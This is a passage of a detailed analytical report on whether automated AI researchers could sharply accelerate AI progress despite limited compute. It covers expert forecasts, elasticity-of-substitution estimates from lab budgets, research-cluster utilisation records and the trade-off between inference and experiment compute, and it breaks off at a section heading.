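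Both groups thought a large acceleration in the growth of physical compute was unlikely, so any tripling would have to come mostly from software. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that about half of current progress comes from growth in training compute. If compute kept growing at its present rate, software would have to improve five times as fast for total progress to triple. The experts' 20% can therefore be read as a rough probability that software progress reaches the fivefold speed-up of *AI 2027* and stays there for two years.

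Participants also gave forecasts assuming that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median barely changed, to 20.5%. However, many experts thought a tripling was more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. METR considers these results only suggestive because the sample was small and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

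Both groups thought improvements after a model's main training were the most likely to speed up. One of Forethought's interviewees had similarly thought that a lack of talent limited fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, more than a lack of chips did. Fine-tuning used a small fraction of compute in 2024. But companies began to expand reinforcement learning greatly that year, and by late 2025 Kokotajlo expected it to use most training compute. Work after the main training is therefore no longer a reliable way around a shortage of chips.

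In the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, some participants saw a shortage of compute as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought that AI could easily produce many ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. A system that can't judge an idea in advance has to test it, which uses compute, so enough copies producing ideas this way could make a shortage of compute much worse.

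### How the forecasts compare with 2026

The forecasts are not fully independent, because Kokotajlo and Lifland used Forethought's interviews in one of the two methods behind their estimate of 25. Forethought found its interviewees through professional contacts, and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The interviewees' explanations of what would slow research down deserve more trust than their numerical estimates, because they know from experience why runs queue or why a small test can mislead, but none of them has worked with 900 times the labour.

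Events since then support Kokotajlo and Lifland's expectation that engineering would speed up first. Anthropic's code output has grown much faster than its pace of research. In its report on the Mythos Preview model, quoted by Kwa, the company says the acceleration is in "engineering execution rather than research judgment".

Nobody has yet tested the fivefold estimate, because coding is not yet 100 times as fast. A rough check is to combine Kwa's simple formula with Greenblatt's exponents, keeping Kwa's assumption that coding once took half of researchers' time. By this calculation, research would be 3.5 times as fast if coding were 100 times as fast. That is just above the bottom of Kokotajlo and Lifland's range of 3.4 to 10, so five may be somewhat high.

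In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI speeds up software progress by a factor of 1.5 by early 2026. In August the AI Futures Project judged that real progress was at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and that the speed-up of research was further behind than most other measures. That gap is partly due to the project lowering its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of the scenario.

Companies have already made some of the gains in the fivefold estimate. In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that medium-sized experiments often ran overnight with nobody watching, and OpenAI's agents now do some of that monitoring. Kokotajlo and Lifland's baseline was research without any AI newer than 2024. If AI already makes research 1.8 times as fast, as Kwa's method suggests for Anthropic, research would have to become about 2.8 times as fast as it is now to reach the fivefold estimate.

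## Economic estimates of how far labour can replace compute

Economists have tried to calculate how much abundant labour would speed up AI research from what AI companies spend on staff and chips, rather than by asking experts. The result depends mostly on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If this elasticity is within the range economists have found in other industries, unlimited labour would make research between two and a hundred times as fast. The first study to estimate the elasticity for AI laboratories got two results, one above the range for other industries and one below it.

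### How the formula produces a ceiling

Most of this work uses a formula with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which economists often use to describe how labour and machinery combine in production:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

For AI research, Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour. If K and L are both 1 today, Y is also 1, and a Y of 3 means progress three times as fast as today. ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Kwa's σ was for substitution between code and other research work. The weight α measures how much compute matters at the starting point. If α is 0.5, 1% more compute raises Y by about 0.5%.

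Suppose a company adds labour without limit but gets no more chips, so K stays at 1. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. At ρ = −0.4, for example, a thousand times the labour makes L^ρ just 0.06. The labour term disappears and leaves a ceiling:

Y = α^(1/ρ)

With α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.4, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), so research can't go more than about 5.7 times as fast as today, however many researchers the company adds.

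| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour (α = 0.5) | Pace with 1,000 times the labour (α = 0.5) | Ceiling (α = 0.5) | Ceiling (α = 0.59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.7 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 | 14 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 | 202 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None | None |

When ρ is 0, the formula turns into K^α × L^(1−α), which has no ceiling. Greenblatt's rough formula is an example.

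The choice of ρ makes little difference to the estimated speed-up while labour has grown only a few times over. If researchers are 2.83 times as productive, as in Kwa's simplest model of Anthropic, research goes 1.6 times as fast at ρ = −0.4 and 1.7 times as fast at ρ = 0. Nobody can measure the pace of research accurately enough to tell from the speed-ups of 2026 which value of ρ is right.

The ceiling also depends on α, which many discussions set to 0.5. A company's accounts can provide a better figure. If the company spends its budget well, its last dollar of salaries adds as much to research as its last dollar of chips, and α equals compute's share of total spending on salaries and chips. This share does not depend on how researchers divide their hours. In the thirty-day project, compute-light work took 80% of the working hours, but chips took 82% of the spending, so α would be 0.82.

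The Information reported that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. That makes α about 0.59 and lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 3.8 at ρ = −0.4, and from 32 to 14 at ρ = −0.2. A company that can't get all the chips it wants may value compute at more than its price, which would make the true α higher and the ceilings lower.

### Two answers from the same budgets

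Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by studying how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and chips as prices changed. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024, and eleven of these came from DeepMind.

Their method assumes that each company does its research as cheaply as it can. Such a company adjusts its mix until an extra dollar buys the same amount of research whether it goes on staff or chips. Under the CES formula, this gives

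ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + a constant,

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute and σ is 0.7, the company increases its compute per employee by about 7%. With a σ of 2 it would increase it by about 20%. A regression of compute per employee on relative prices therefore gives σ directly. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI did none of the research labour before 2025, so L is the number of human staff.

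Compute became far cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and compute per employee rose by even more. The regression gave a σ of 2.58. The standard error was 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. At that value of σ, labour replaces compute easily, and a fixed supply of compute puts no ceiling on research output.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. They calculated this number as x × K/T, where T is the compute used for training frontier models and x allows for learning from smaller runs. If a run at a thousandth of frontier size is informative enough, x is 1,000. The equation becomes

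ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T + a constant.

This time σ was −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments. But with the larger standard error, σ could be as high as about 0.7, so the result is also compatible with a ceiling of five or six.

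The two results differ because each operation on a chip became cheaper relative to wages, while frontier models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Over the same period, companies shifted spending from staff towards compute. If compute is priced per operation, this shift means companies were using it to replace staff, since they spent a larger share of their budget on it as it became cheaper. If it is priced per near-frontier experiment, they spent a larger share on it even though it had become more expensive, probably because they couldn't do without it.

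The evidence that labour easily replaces raw compute is less secure than Whitfill and Wu's main result suggests. When they calculated compute prices differently, the σ for raw compute fell from 2.58 to 0.89. A σ slightly below 1 implies a ceiling, although a very high one of about 325 at α = 0.5. This test is therefore an exception to their description of the results as qualitatively similar in every robustness test. Using only the years from 2020 gave a σ of 1.49.

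### Research compute drops out of the second estimate

The near-frontier estimate has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company's research compute (K) was a third of its training compute (T) in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments, x × K/T, is therefore always x/3, although the estimate relies on changes in that number to measure how companies respond to prices.

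Substituting T/3 for K shows what the regression measures. The left side, ln(K/L), becomes ln T − ln 3 − ln L, so T now appears on both sides of the equation. Moving everything except headcount to the right gives

ln L = b ln T − σ ln(w/r) + a constant.

A regression in this form gives exactly the same σ as the original but does not include research compute. For a given amount of training compute, σ measures only how much smaller a company's headcount is when wages are higher relative to chip prices. Headcount was actually about 0.1% higher for each 1% rise in relative wages, which is why the estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory also requires b to equal σ, but the regression does not impose this. The original regression explains 98% of the variation, but this close fit is not reassuring because the same series is on both sides.

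The headcounts come from the data company PitchBook and are a rough measure of research labour because they include operations and product staff. Whitfill and Wu note that this causes no bias if the ratio of researchers to other staff stayed constant, but that seems unlikely at a company like OpenAI, which grew from a research laboratory into a large consumer business.

Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that the near-frontier estimate "could be badly wrong" if the one-third ratio changed over time. For example, if companies ran 1% more near-frontier experiments for a given amount of training compute with every 1% rise in relative wages, the estimate would be 0.90 instead of −0.10. The first regression uses the same one-third ratio, so it really measures training compute per employee.

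The ratio of research to training spending came from a report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. According to Epoch AI, press reports put that spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models and $1 billion for research. But the $1 billion was an accounting charge that spread research costs over several years. Epoch AI assumes the period was two years and estimates that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research, which would make the ratio two-thirds. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI combines them into $5 billion of research and development compute.

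According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), only 9.6% of this spending went to the training runs that produced released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, models that OpenAI never released and other development work. This other work cost about nine times as much as the final runs, not a third as much. The comparison with released models is the relevant one because Whitfill and Wu took their training compute from Epoch AI's data on those models.

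Even an error this large would change only the constant in the regression, not σ, if it were the same every year. An error that changed over time would affect σ, and no published figures for earlier years rule this out. By the same calculation, the ratio was about seven at Z.ai and a little over three at MiniMax, so it does vary between companies.

OpenAI's broader spending also suggests a higher α. Whitfill and Wu assume that salaries make up 40% of total pay, so $700 million in salaries would imply $1.75 billion in pay. Combining this with the $4.5 billion of compute that did not go to final training runs gives an α of 0.72, which lowers the ceilings to 2.3 at ρ = −0.4 and 5.1 at ρ = −0.2. The compute figure may include spending outside research, but the pay figure also includes staff who were not researchers.

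These figures are already old. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was due to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If pay has grown more slowly than spending on research compute, α is higher today than in 2024.

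### Epoch AI's case for a ceiling, and the replies

Before Whitfill and Wu's study, the debate relied on figures from other industries. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites Oberfield and Raval's (2014) estimate that σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.4. Epoch AI argues that if AI research is similar, a runaway acceleration from better software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

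Epoch AI adds that, of the software fields it examined, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each at three to four times a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but Epoch AI accepts that it doesn't show whether labour could replace them. It also points out that decades of better programming tools have not caused an explosion in research. It calls all this evidence low-quality and doesn't rule out a σ of 1 or more.

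A σ of 0.7 is hard to reconcile with how companies spend on raw compute. The formula treats labour and compute alike, so it also sets a ceiling on what a company could gain by adding chips to a fixed staff. As chips got cheaper, companies should have spent a smaller share of their budgets on them, but they spent a larger share. Counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute therefore makes a stronger case for a low ceiling on the gains from adding labour, because those experiments became more expensive.

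In a reply to Epoch AI, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson reports that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. He notes that they often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold. Automated research could change that ratio by a factor of thousands, and nobody has tested the CES formula over such a range.

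Davidson also points out that studies covering longer periods tend to find a ρ closer to zero. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because companies can't make good use of a sudden influx of workers until they find new ways to produce things. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. But they would have to find out which new methods succeed, and if that takes training runs, thinking faster won't make the runs finish sooner. The long-run evidence also comes from economies that were accumulating machinery, so it is a poor guide to what happens when labour grows a thousandfold while the stock of chips stays fixed.

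Economic estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers may become smarter and faster too. Greater intelligence raises the ceiling if it lets researchers learn more from each chip-hour, because this effectively increases K, and the ceiling rises in proportion. If it only lets one researcher do the work of ten, L increases and the ceiling does not change. Claude Opus 5.5's 2.3-fold advantage in TasteVal would raise a ceiling from 5.7 to 13 if it applied to all of a company's experiments, but nobody has measured such a gain at large scale.

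Davidson gives more weight to the fact that experiments come to need less compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability with the same compute, so it is wrong to treat the number of experiments as fixed. The usual reply is that researchers need to experiment on models near the frontier. Better algorithms also make frontier models more capable, so an experiment on a model of near-frontier ability uses as much compute as before.

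Davidson responds that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller runs. He adds that frontier training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could a decade ago. He argues that if such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

That historical argument is weaker for a single company. A laboratory that multiplies its budget by a hundred can train a model with a hundred times the compute and still run as many experiments at a thousandth of that model's scale as it did before. In 2024, nine-tenths of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute went to something other than final training runs, which doesn't suggest that it had stopped running large experiments.

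The argument about extrapolation is harder to judge. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, considers it a crux whether algorithmic improvements carry over from small models to large ones. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write that the evidence is mixed: small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs in some cases and might learn to do it better. The limited data they cite suggest that a software-driven intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs.

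Davidson also argues that a company needs only one route to better AI that avoids large experiments, such as building better tools around an existing model or having models generate their own training data. A formula fitted to research as a whole would not capture a switch to such a route. But if a company puts all its labour into one kind of improvement, it will use up the easy gains there sooner. Work done after a model's main training used to need little compute, but it no longer does.

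After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, Davidson considers a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. These judgements resemble those of the researchers who imagined 900 times the labour, so they are not independent evidence. At 900 times the labour, the formula gives a speed-up of 4.8 at ρ = −0.4 and 10 at ρ = −0.2, both within the range those researchers gave.

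Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, assuming that α is 0.5. If α were 0.59, his doubts about ceilings below 30 would rule out values of ρ under about −0.16. With a thousand times the labour, the formula gives a speed-up of 10 if ρ is −0.2 and 32 if ρ is 0, although he thinks the differences within his range are small until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. He defines such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year, with no new hardware.

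### When better algorithms feed back into research

The CES formula describes the pace of research at one moment. It leaves out the effect of past discoveries, which could raise the pace further or make the next discovery harder. Someone could therefore accept a low σ and still object that a static ceiling doesn't settle how far research could accelerate.

Whitfill and Wu put the formula inside a model of growth:

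dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of algorithms, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and F is the CES formula. The constant θ sets the scale. If φ is below 1, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. If λ is below 1, researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. Once AI can replace researchers, better algorithms let the company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so L grows with A.

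If σ is above 1, growth becomes explosive when φ + λ > 1. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is φ + (1 − α)λ > 1, which is harder to meet. If σ is below 1, fixed compute limits F, and explosive growth requires φ > 1. But if φ were above 1, human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Economists often combine φ and λ into the returns to research effort, r = λ/(1 − φ). In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, automated research effort is the only input, and growth becomes explosive if r is above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI, with substantial uncertainty. Those values are high enough for explosive growth if compute doesn't matter, but if σ is 1 and α is 0.59, r has to exceed 2.4. Compute could therefore prevent an explosion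 even without a hard ceiling. Davidson disagrees and considers the returns comfortably high enough when ρ is 0.

The conclusion changes again if better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as fast as they reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers. Both inputs to F then grow in proportion to A, the ceiling disappears, and an r above 1 is enough whatever σ is. If research needs near-frontier experiments, this gain cancels out, because the same algorithms also improve the frontier model that the experiments must keep up with. A company could avoid this for a while by keeping its frontier model at the same level of ability and using each improvement to run more experiments.

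*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds up all the ways in which a 1% improvement in algorithms affects the rate of further improvement. Progress accelerates by itself if the total effect is more than 1%. That total can change, so an acceleration may start and then fade. In the CES formula with α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.4, for example, 1% more labour raises the pace by 0.5% today, by 0.28% once labour has grown tenfold, and by 0.06% once it has grown a thousandfold.

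Cunningham and colleagues calculate from existing data that AI progress can sustain its own acceleration only if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising. The estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it shares those reports' weaknesses.

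Models of this kind define compute differently. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes only the inference compute that runs automated researchers, and its σ describes how easily one research task replaces another. The model leaves out experiment compute, although the paper notes that this could be a strong complement to labour, so its σ can't fill the gap left by Whitfill and Wu.

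Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, took the opposite approach and made experiment compute the only input to research. How fast algorithms improve then depends on A and experiment compute, with no term for labour, so automating compute-light work has no effect. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only explosion.

Whitfill and colleagues' model links compute to METR's time horizon, the human working time needed for software tasks that AI agents complete half the time. Both have grown exponentially since 2019. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, they forecast that the time horizon will reach one month in 2033. Extending the past trend gives 2029.

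Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, larger models had longer time horizons, roughly as predicted. The check provides little evidence about labour because it compared models built with the same algorithms, and they acknowledge that other theories predict the same pattern. In an appendix, they add human labour to the model and find that the results barely change if labour growth slows along with compute growth. Automated research would instead speed up labour growth. We can't test that case with data from 2019–2025, because staff and compute increased together.

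### Laboratories with a tenth of the compute

Comparing rich and poor laboratories can avoid some of these problems, because their access to chips differs so much. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If labour replaces compute easily, a company with few chips should be able to keep up by hiring.

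The CES formula shows how much hiring it would take to make up for having less compute. The table sets α to 0.5 and compares two companies with equally good staff, one of which has a tenth of the other's compute.

| σ | Pace of the poorer company with equal staff (richer = 1) | Staff it needs to match the richer company |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.46 | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 0.32 | 10 times as many |
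| 0.83 | 0.28 | 81 times as many |
| 0.71 | 0.24 | No number is enough |

With equal staff, the predicted pace is almost the same whether σ is 0.71 or 1, so we can't tell which value is right from a company falling behind, but the staff needed to catch up differs greatly. If σ were 2.58, a company with a tenth of its rival's compute could match it with only two and a half times the staff, and investors would probably have noticed such a cheap way to catch up.

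Epoch AI concludes that companies like DeepSeek probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. They have talented researchers, and a lack of chips pushes them to look for efficient methods, but richer companies also have talented researchers and pay junior ones about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. A poorer company may therefore fall behind partly because it loses its best people, which would make compute look harder to replace with labour than it is.

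Copying biases estimates in the opposite direction. A company can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, and Epoch AI tentatively estimates that this can cut the compute needed for similar abilities several-fold. DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests with perhaps a tenth of the training compute. That is weak evidence that DeepSeek's researchers replaced experiments with thought, since OpenAI had already shown that such a model was possible. An automated laboratory at the frontier would have no more advanced laboratory to copy.

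Denain and Wu estimate that MiniMax put only 22.6% of its research and development compute into final training runs, and Z.ai 12.3%, even though both could learn from others. MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute over a year, about a thirty-fifth of what OpenAI spent. A company this short of chips has a strong reason to replace experiments with careful thought if it can. MiniMax may have done so to some extent, since its share for final runs is more than twice OpenAI's, but most of the difference comes from an uncertain estimate for its video models. Without their final runs, the share falls to about 12%, which is too low because the total still includes the video models' development costs.

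## What the evidence implies for automated researchers sharing a fixed compute budget

A company with a fixed stock of chips can finish each project much faster without completing any more projects in a year. A hypothetical laboratory shows how this happens, and how much compute AI researchers take from experiments when both run on the same chips.

### Faster projects, but no more of them

The laboratory has 20 researchers, who each work 20 days a month. For simplicity, its 50 chips also run 20 days a month, which gives 1,000 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one chip running for one day). Each project uses 50 GPU-days and takes one researcher 15 days of compute-light work and 5 days of waiting for runs. Each researcher therefore finishes one project a month, and the laboratory completes 20, which is also the most its chips can support.

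Suppose AI makes the compute-light work ten times as fast. The 15 days of that work in each project shrink to 1.5, so a project takes 6.5 days instead of 20. The researchers now have time for about 61 projects a month, but these would need nearly 3,100 GPU-days. The laboratory has only 1,000, so it still completes 20 projects a month.

Most projects may not even finish sooner. The chips get through one project per working day, so if all 20 researchers always have a project under way, the average project still takes 20 days. The researcher works for 1.5 days, the runs take 5, and the project waits in a queue for the other 13.5. The laboratory can cut the total to 6.5 days by starting only one project a day, but that keeps fewer than seven researchers busy.

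The result is very different if some chips are idle before the speed-up. With 2,000 GPU-days a month, the same researchers would have left half the chip time unused. After the speed-up, they could double their output to 40 projects a month, which would use all the chip time. With 3,100 GPU-days, output would triple, in line with the speed-up of each project.

### How full research clusters are

The closest real match to the full laboratory is a pair of Meta research clusters with 24,000 chips between them. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, analysed 11 months of records covering 4 million jobs. Average utilisation was 83% on one and 85% on the other. They call the clusters "fully loaded" and say capacity limited useful output more than lack of work did. People filled these chips before coding agents became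 common, so faster coding would mostly have lengthened the queue.

Jobs can wait in a long queue even when the chips have spare capacity. For *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), Sheinberg, Gupta and Li monitored a Princeton University cluster of 319 chips for ten days in autumn 2024. The median wait was nearly two hours for a job on one chip and two days for a job on several. Yet the cluster used only 29% of its chips' processing capacity.

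This was partly because each job reserved whole chips, even if it needed only a small part of one. Users also had to say in advance how long a job would run, and only about 20% came within a factor of two. A third of jobs hit their time limit. These poor estimates kept the scheduling software from packing jobs together well. The cluster is a weak guide to an AI company because computer scientists accounted for only 5% of the reserved chip time, and chemists for far more. But it shows that a laboratory can have a queue and spare capacity at once.

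The two utilisation figures are also hard to compare, because Meta's probably counts chips that a job has reserved, while Princeton's counts how many of each chip's processing units are working. Sheinberg and colleagues point out that a common monitoring tool can report 100% for a job that uses one of a chip's 108 units. According to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), median utilisation was 97% and 99% by the usual measure in Shanghai AI Laboratory's two language-model clusters, which had 4,704 chips in 2023, but typically only about 40% of the processing units were active.

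The Shanghai records also show that a queue can result from an organization's priorities. Evaluation jobs waited longest, although they were short and needed few chips. The laboratory had reserved most of its chips for large training runs, so evaluations had to share the rest. On one cluster, evaluations made up 93% of jobs but used 0.8% of the chip time. Large jobs also disrupt small ones at Meta. One job on 1,024 chips failed and restarted 35 times, interrupting other jobs 548 times.

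Better engineering can recover some of the unused chip time. During one coding evaluation at a Shanghai laboratory, the chip was idle for about half the time while software loaded the model, prepared the data and checked the answers. The laboratory reorganised its evaluations and finished them up to 1.8 times as fast.

The largest runs leave less idle capacity to recover. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster where one team developed a Japanese medical language model. Median utilisation was about 20% for jobs on one or two machines, with eight chips each, and 98% for jobs on 17 to 32 machines. Jobs on four machines or fewer took only 4.6% of the chip time, so even packing the small jobs perfectly would have freed very little.

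### Getting more from each GPU-day

Thinking can raise output even when every chip is busy, because it can prevent faulty runs. Suppose such runs waste 30% of the hypothetical laboratory's chip time, so that only 35 of each project's 50 GPU-days are useful. If automated researchers prevented every faulty run, 1,000 GPU-days would support 28.6 projects instead of 20, or 1.43 times as many.

They might also find that half the work, measured in chip time, can run at a quarter of the size. A project would then need 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 times as much compute, so the same budget would produce 1.6 times the output. If the two savings don't overlap, together they give 2.29 times the output, or about 46 projects a month. This is close to the 2.3-fold gain of the best model in TasteVal, though that test used small problems.

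Cluster records give little support for a saving as large as 30% from preventing coding errors. In Shanghai, around 40% of jobs failed, but most programming mistakes stopped a job within minutes. Errors in users' scripts accounted for about 3% of failed jobs' chip time, while hardware and network faults, which perfect code would not prevent, accounted for 82%. On the SAKURAONE cluster, 17% of jobs failed, but they used only 0.3% of all chip time.

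Jobs that users cancelled took 73.5% of the time on that cluster. Much of this cancelling was good practice, because the team often set a generous limit on a run's length and stopped the run once the model no longer improved. This suggests that people already make some of the savings that forecasters expect from early stopping.

A 30% saving would therefore have to come mainly from avoiding experiments on misguided questions, which some of Forethought's interviewees counted as bugs. The clusters' records can't show how common these experiments are, because those that run to the end look like successes.

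Saving compute through smaller runs is difficult for a different reason. More than 90% of jobs on Meta's clusters fitted on a single server, but those jobs used less than 10% of the chip time. Jobs on at least 256 chips used 66% of the time on one cluster and 52% on the other. A company that wants to shrink half its work, measured by chip time, has to shrink some of these large runs, whose results are the hardest to get at small scale.

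Small tests can mislead even when the model stays the same size. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment in which AI agents try to improve a language model. In one trial, Qwen3.8-27B tried to improve itself and compared several versions on six tasks. The version it chose scored 0.75 on those tasks, against 0.58 for the original, but on the full set of 37 tasks it scored 0.563, against 0.567 for the original. Testing on only six tasks saved chip time but led the model to choose a version that was no better than the original.

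### Paying for the thinking

Unlike people, automated researchers need chips even to read and review. If their inference takes 20% of the hypothetical laboratory's budget, 800 GPU-days remain for experiments, and the gain falls from 2.29 to 1.83. The laboratory then completes about 37 projects a month, each using 22 GPU-days for experiments and 5.5 for inference.

The laboratory would still do better than before the speed-up if inference took less than 56% of the budget. Above that, it would do better with slower human researchers and the original runs, at least if it counted only chips and not salaries.

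Inference can easily pass that level when experiments are small. The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues gave unpublished research questions spent 74% and 95% of their money on AI models and the rest on chips for experiments. In TasteVal, that share was 65% for the best model. *ResearchGym* (2026), another test of AI agents on research problems, allows $10 for model calls and 12 hours on one chip. If the chip costs no more than the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume for a newer chip, model calls get at least a quarter of the budget.

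Heavy use of agents would also exceed the invented laboratory's compute budget. Its 1,000 GPU-days a month cost $60,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and 20 people using that much would cost more than $240,000 a month. Serving a model may cost far less than its price, but a laboratory this small would still have to limit how much inference its agents use.

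Kokotajlo and Lifland assume a much lower share, 5%, for a frontier company that runs vast experiments. They imagine a company in 2027 with the equivalent of 10 million H100 chips. It uses half a million of them to run 200,000 copies of an AI researcher, or 2.5 chips per copy.

The formula with constant elasticity of substitution can suggest what share of its chips a company should use for inference. The best split is the one at which an extra chip would add as much to research through inference as through experiments. In the formula, this happens when inference's share equals the elasticity of the pace of research with respect to labour. For example, if 1% more labour would speed up research by 0.28%, inference should get 28% of the chips. With α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.4, the best share is 28% once labour has grown tenfold and about 6% once it has grown 900-fold. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 5% is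 therefore reasonable if compute is hard to replace. If ρ is 0, the best share stays at 50% however much labour the company has.

If a company kept using half its research chips to run automated researchers long after labour had become abundant, that would suggest it could still replace experiments with thought, provided it divided its chips well.

*PrimeScientist* (2026) tests a related trade-off. It describes an AI research system that plans which directions to pursue, using tokens from the same budget as the research itself. With a million tokens for each of six tasks, the system made 112 research attempts, while a simpler system called AutoResearch made 158. Its results were comparable or better. Planning left fewer tokens for attempts, but each attempt contributed more on average. In a laboratory where each attempt also needs compute for experiments, making 29% fewer attempts could save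 some of that compute too.

An agent can also waste chips by holding on to them while it decides what to do next. In Meng and colleagues' environment, agents work on ordinary processors and use AI chips only when they submit a job. They can also run several experiments in parallel and cancel the unpromising ones. If a company gave every agent its own chips, it would pay for those chips even while the agents were reading.

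### Many AI researchers or a few

A company must also decide how many AI researchers should share its experiment compute. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, studied this at Meta with agents that compete in 30 past machine-learning competitions. Each agent has one chip, and the score is the percentage of entrants that the system would have beaten. They fitted a formula to results from one, two, four and eight agents:

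P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1).

N is the number of agents, t is the running time in hours, and the logarithms are to base 10. Adding agents or time helps, but each addition helps less than the last. The formula can be used to find the best way to divide a fixed budget, such as 72 chip-hours.

| Agents | Hours each | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 63.0 |
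| 2 | 36 | 66.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 68.2 |
| 8 | 9 | 68.4 |
| 24 | 3 | 65.7 |
| 72 | 1 | 58.1 |

Eight agents do better than one with the same compute, and they finish in an eighth of the time. With 72 agents, each has too little time to learn from its experiments, and the score falls below that of a single agent. The last two rows extrapolate well beyond the data, so the exact turning point is uncertain. The chip-hours exclude the compute used to run Gemini 3.0 Pro, the model behind the agents.

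The advantage of eight agents depends on sharing what they find. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also tried eight agents that started every solution from scratch and could not see each other's work. These agents improved quickly at first, then levelled off where a single agent eventually ended up, so the seven extra chips sped up progress but did not improve the final result.

If a company runs thousands of copies of one model, they may all have the same blind spots. Sharing results reduces duplicated work, but it can't correct an error that every copy makes. Kokotajlo and Lifland made a wild guess that shared blind spots would slow fully automated research to between 0.28 and 0.95 times the pace it would otherwise have.

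### Research without new runs

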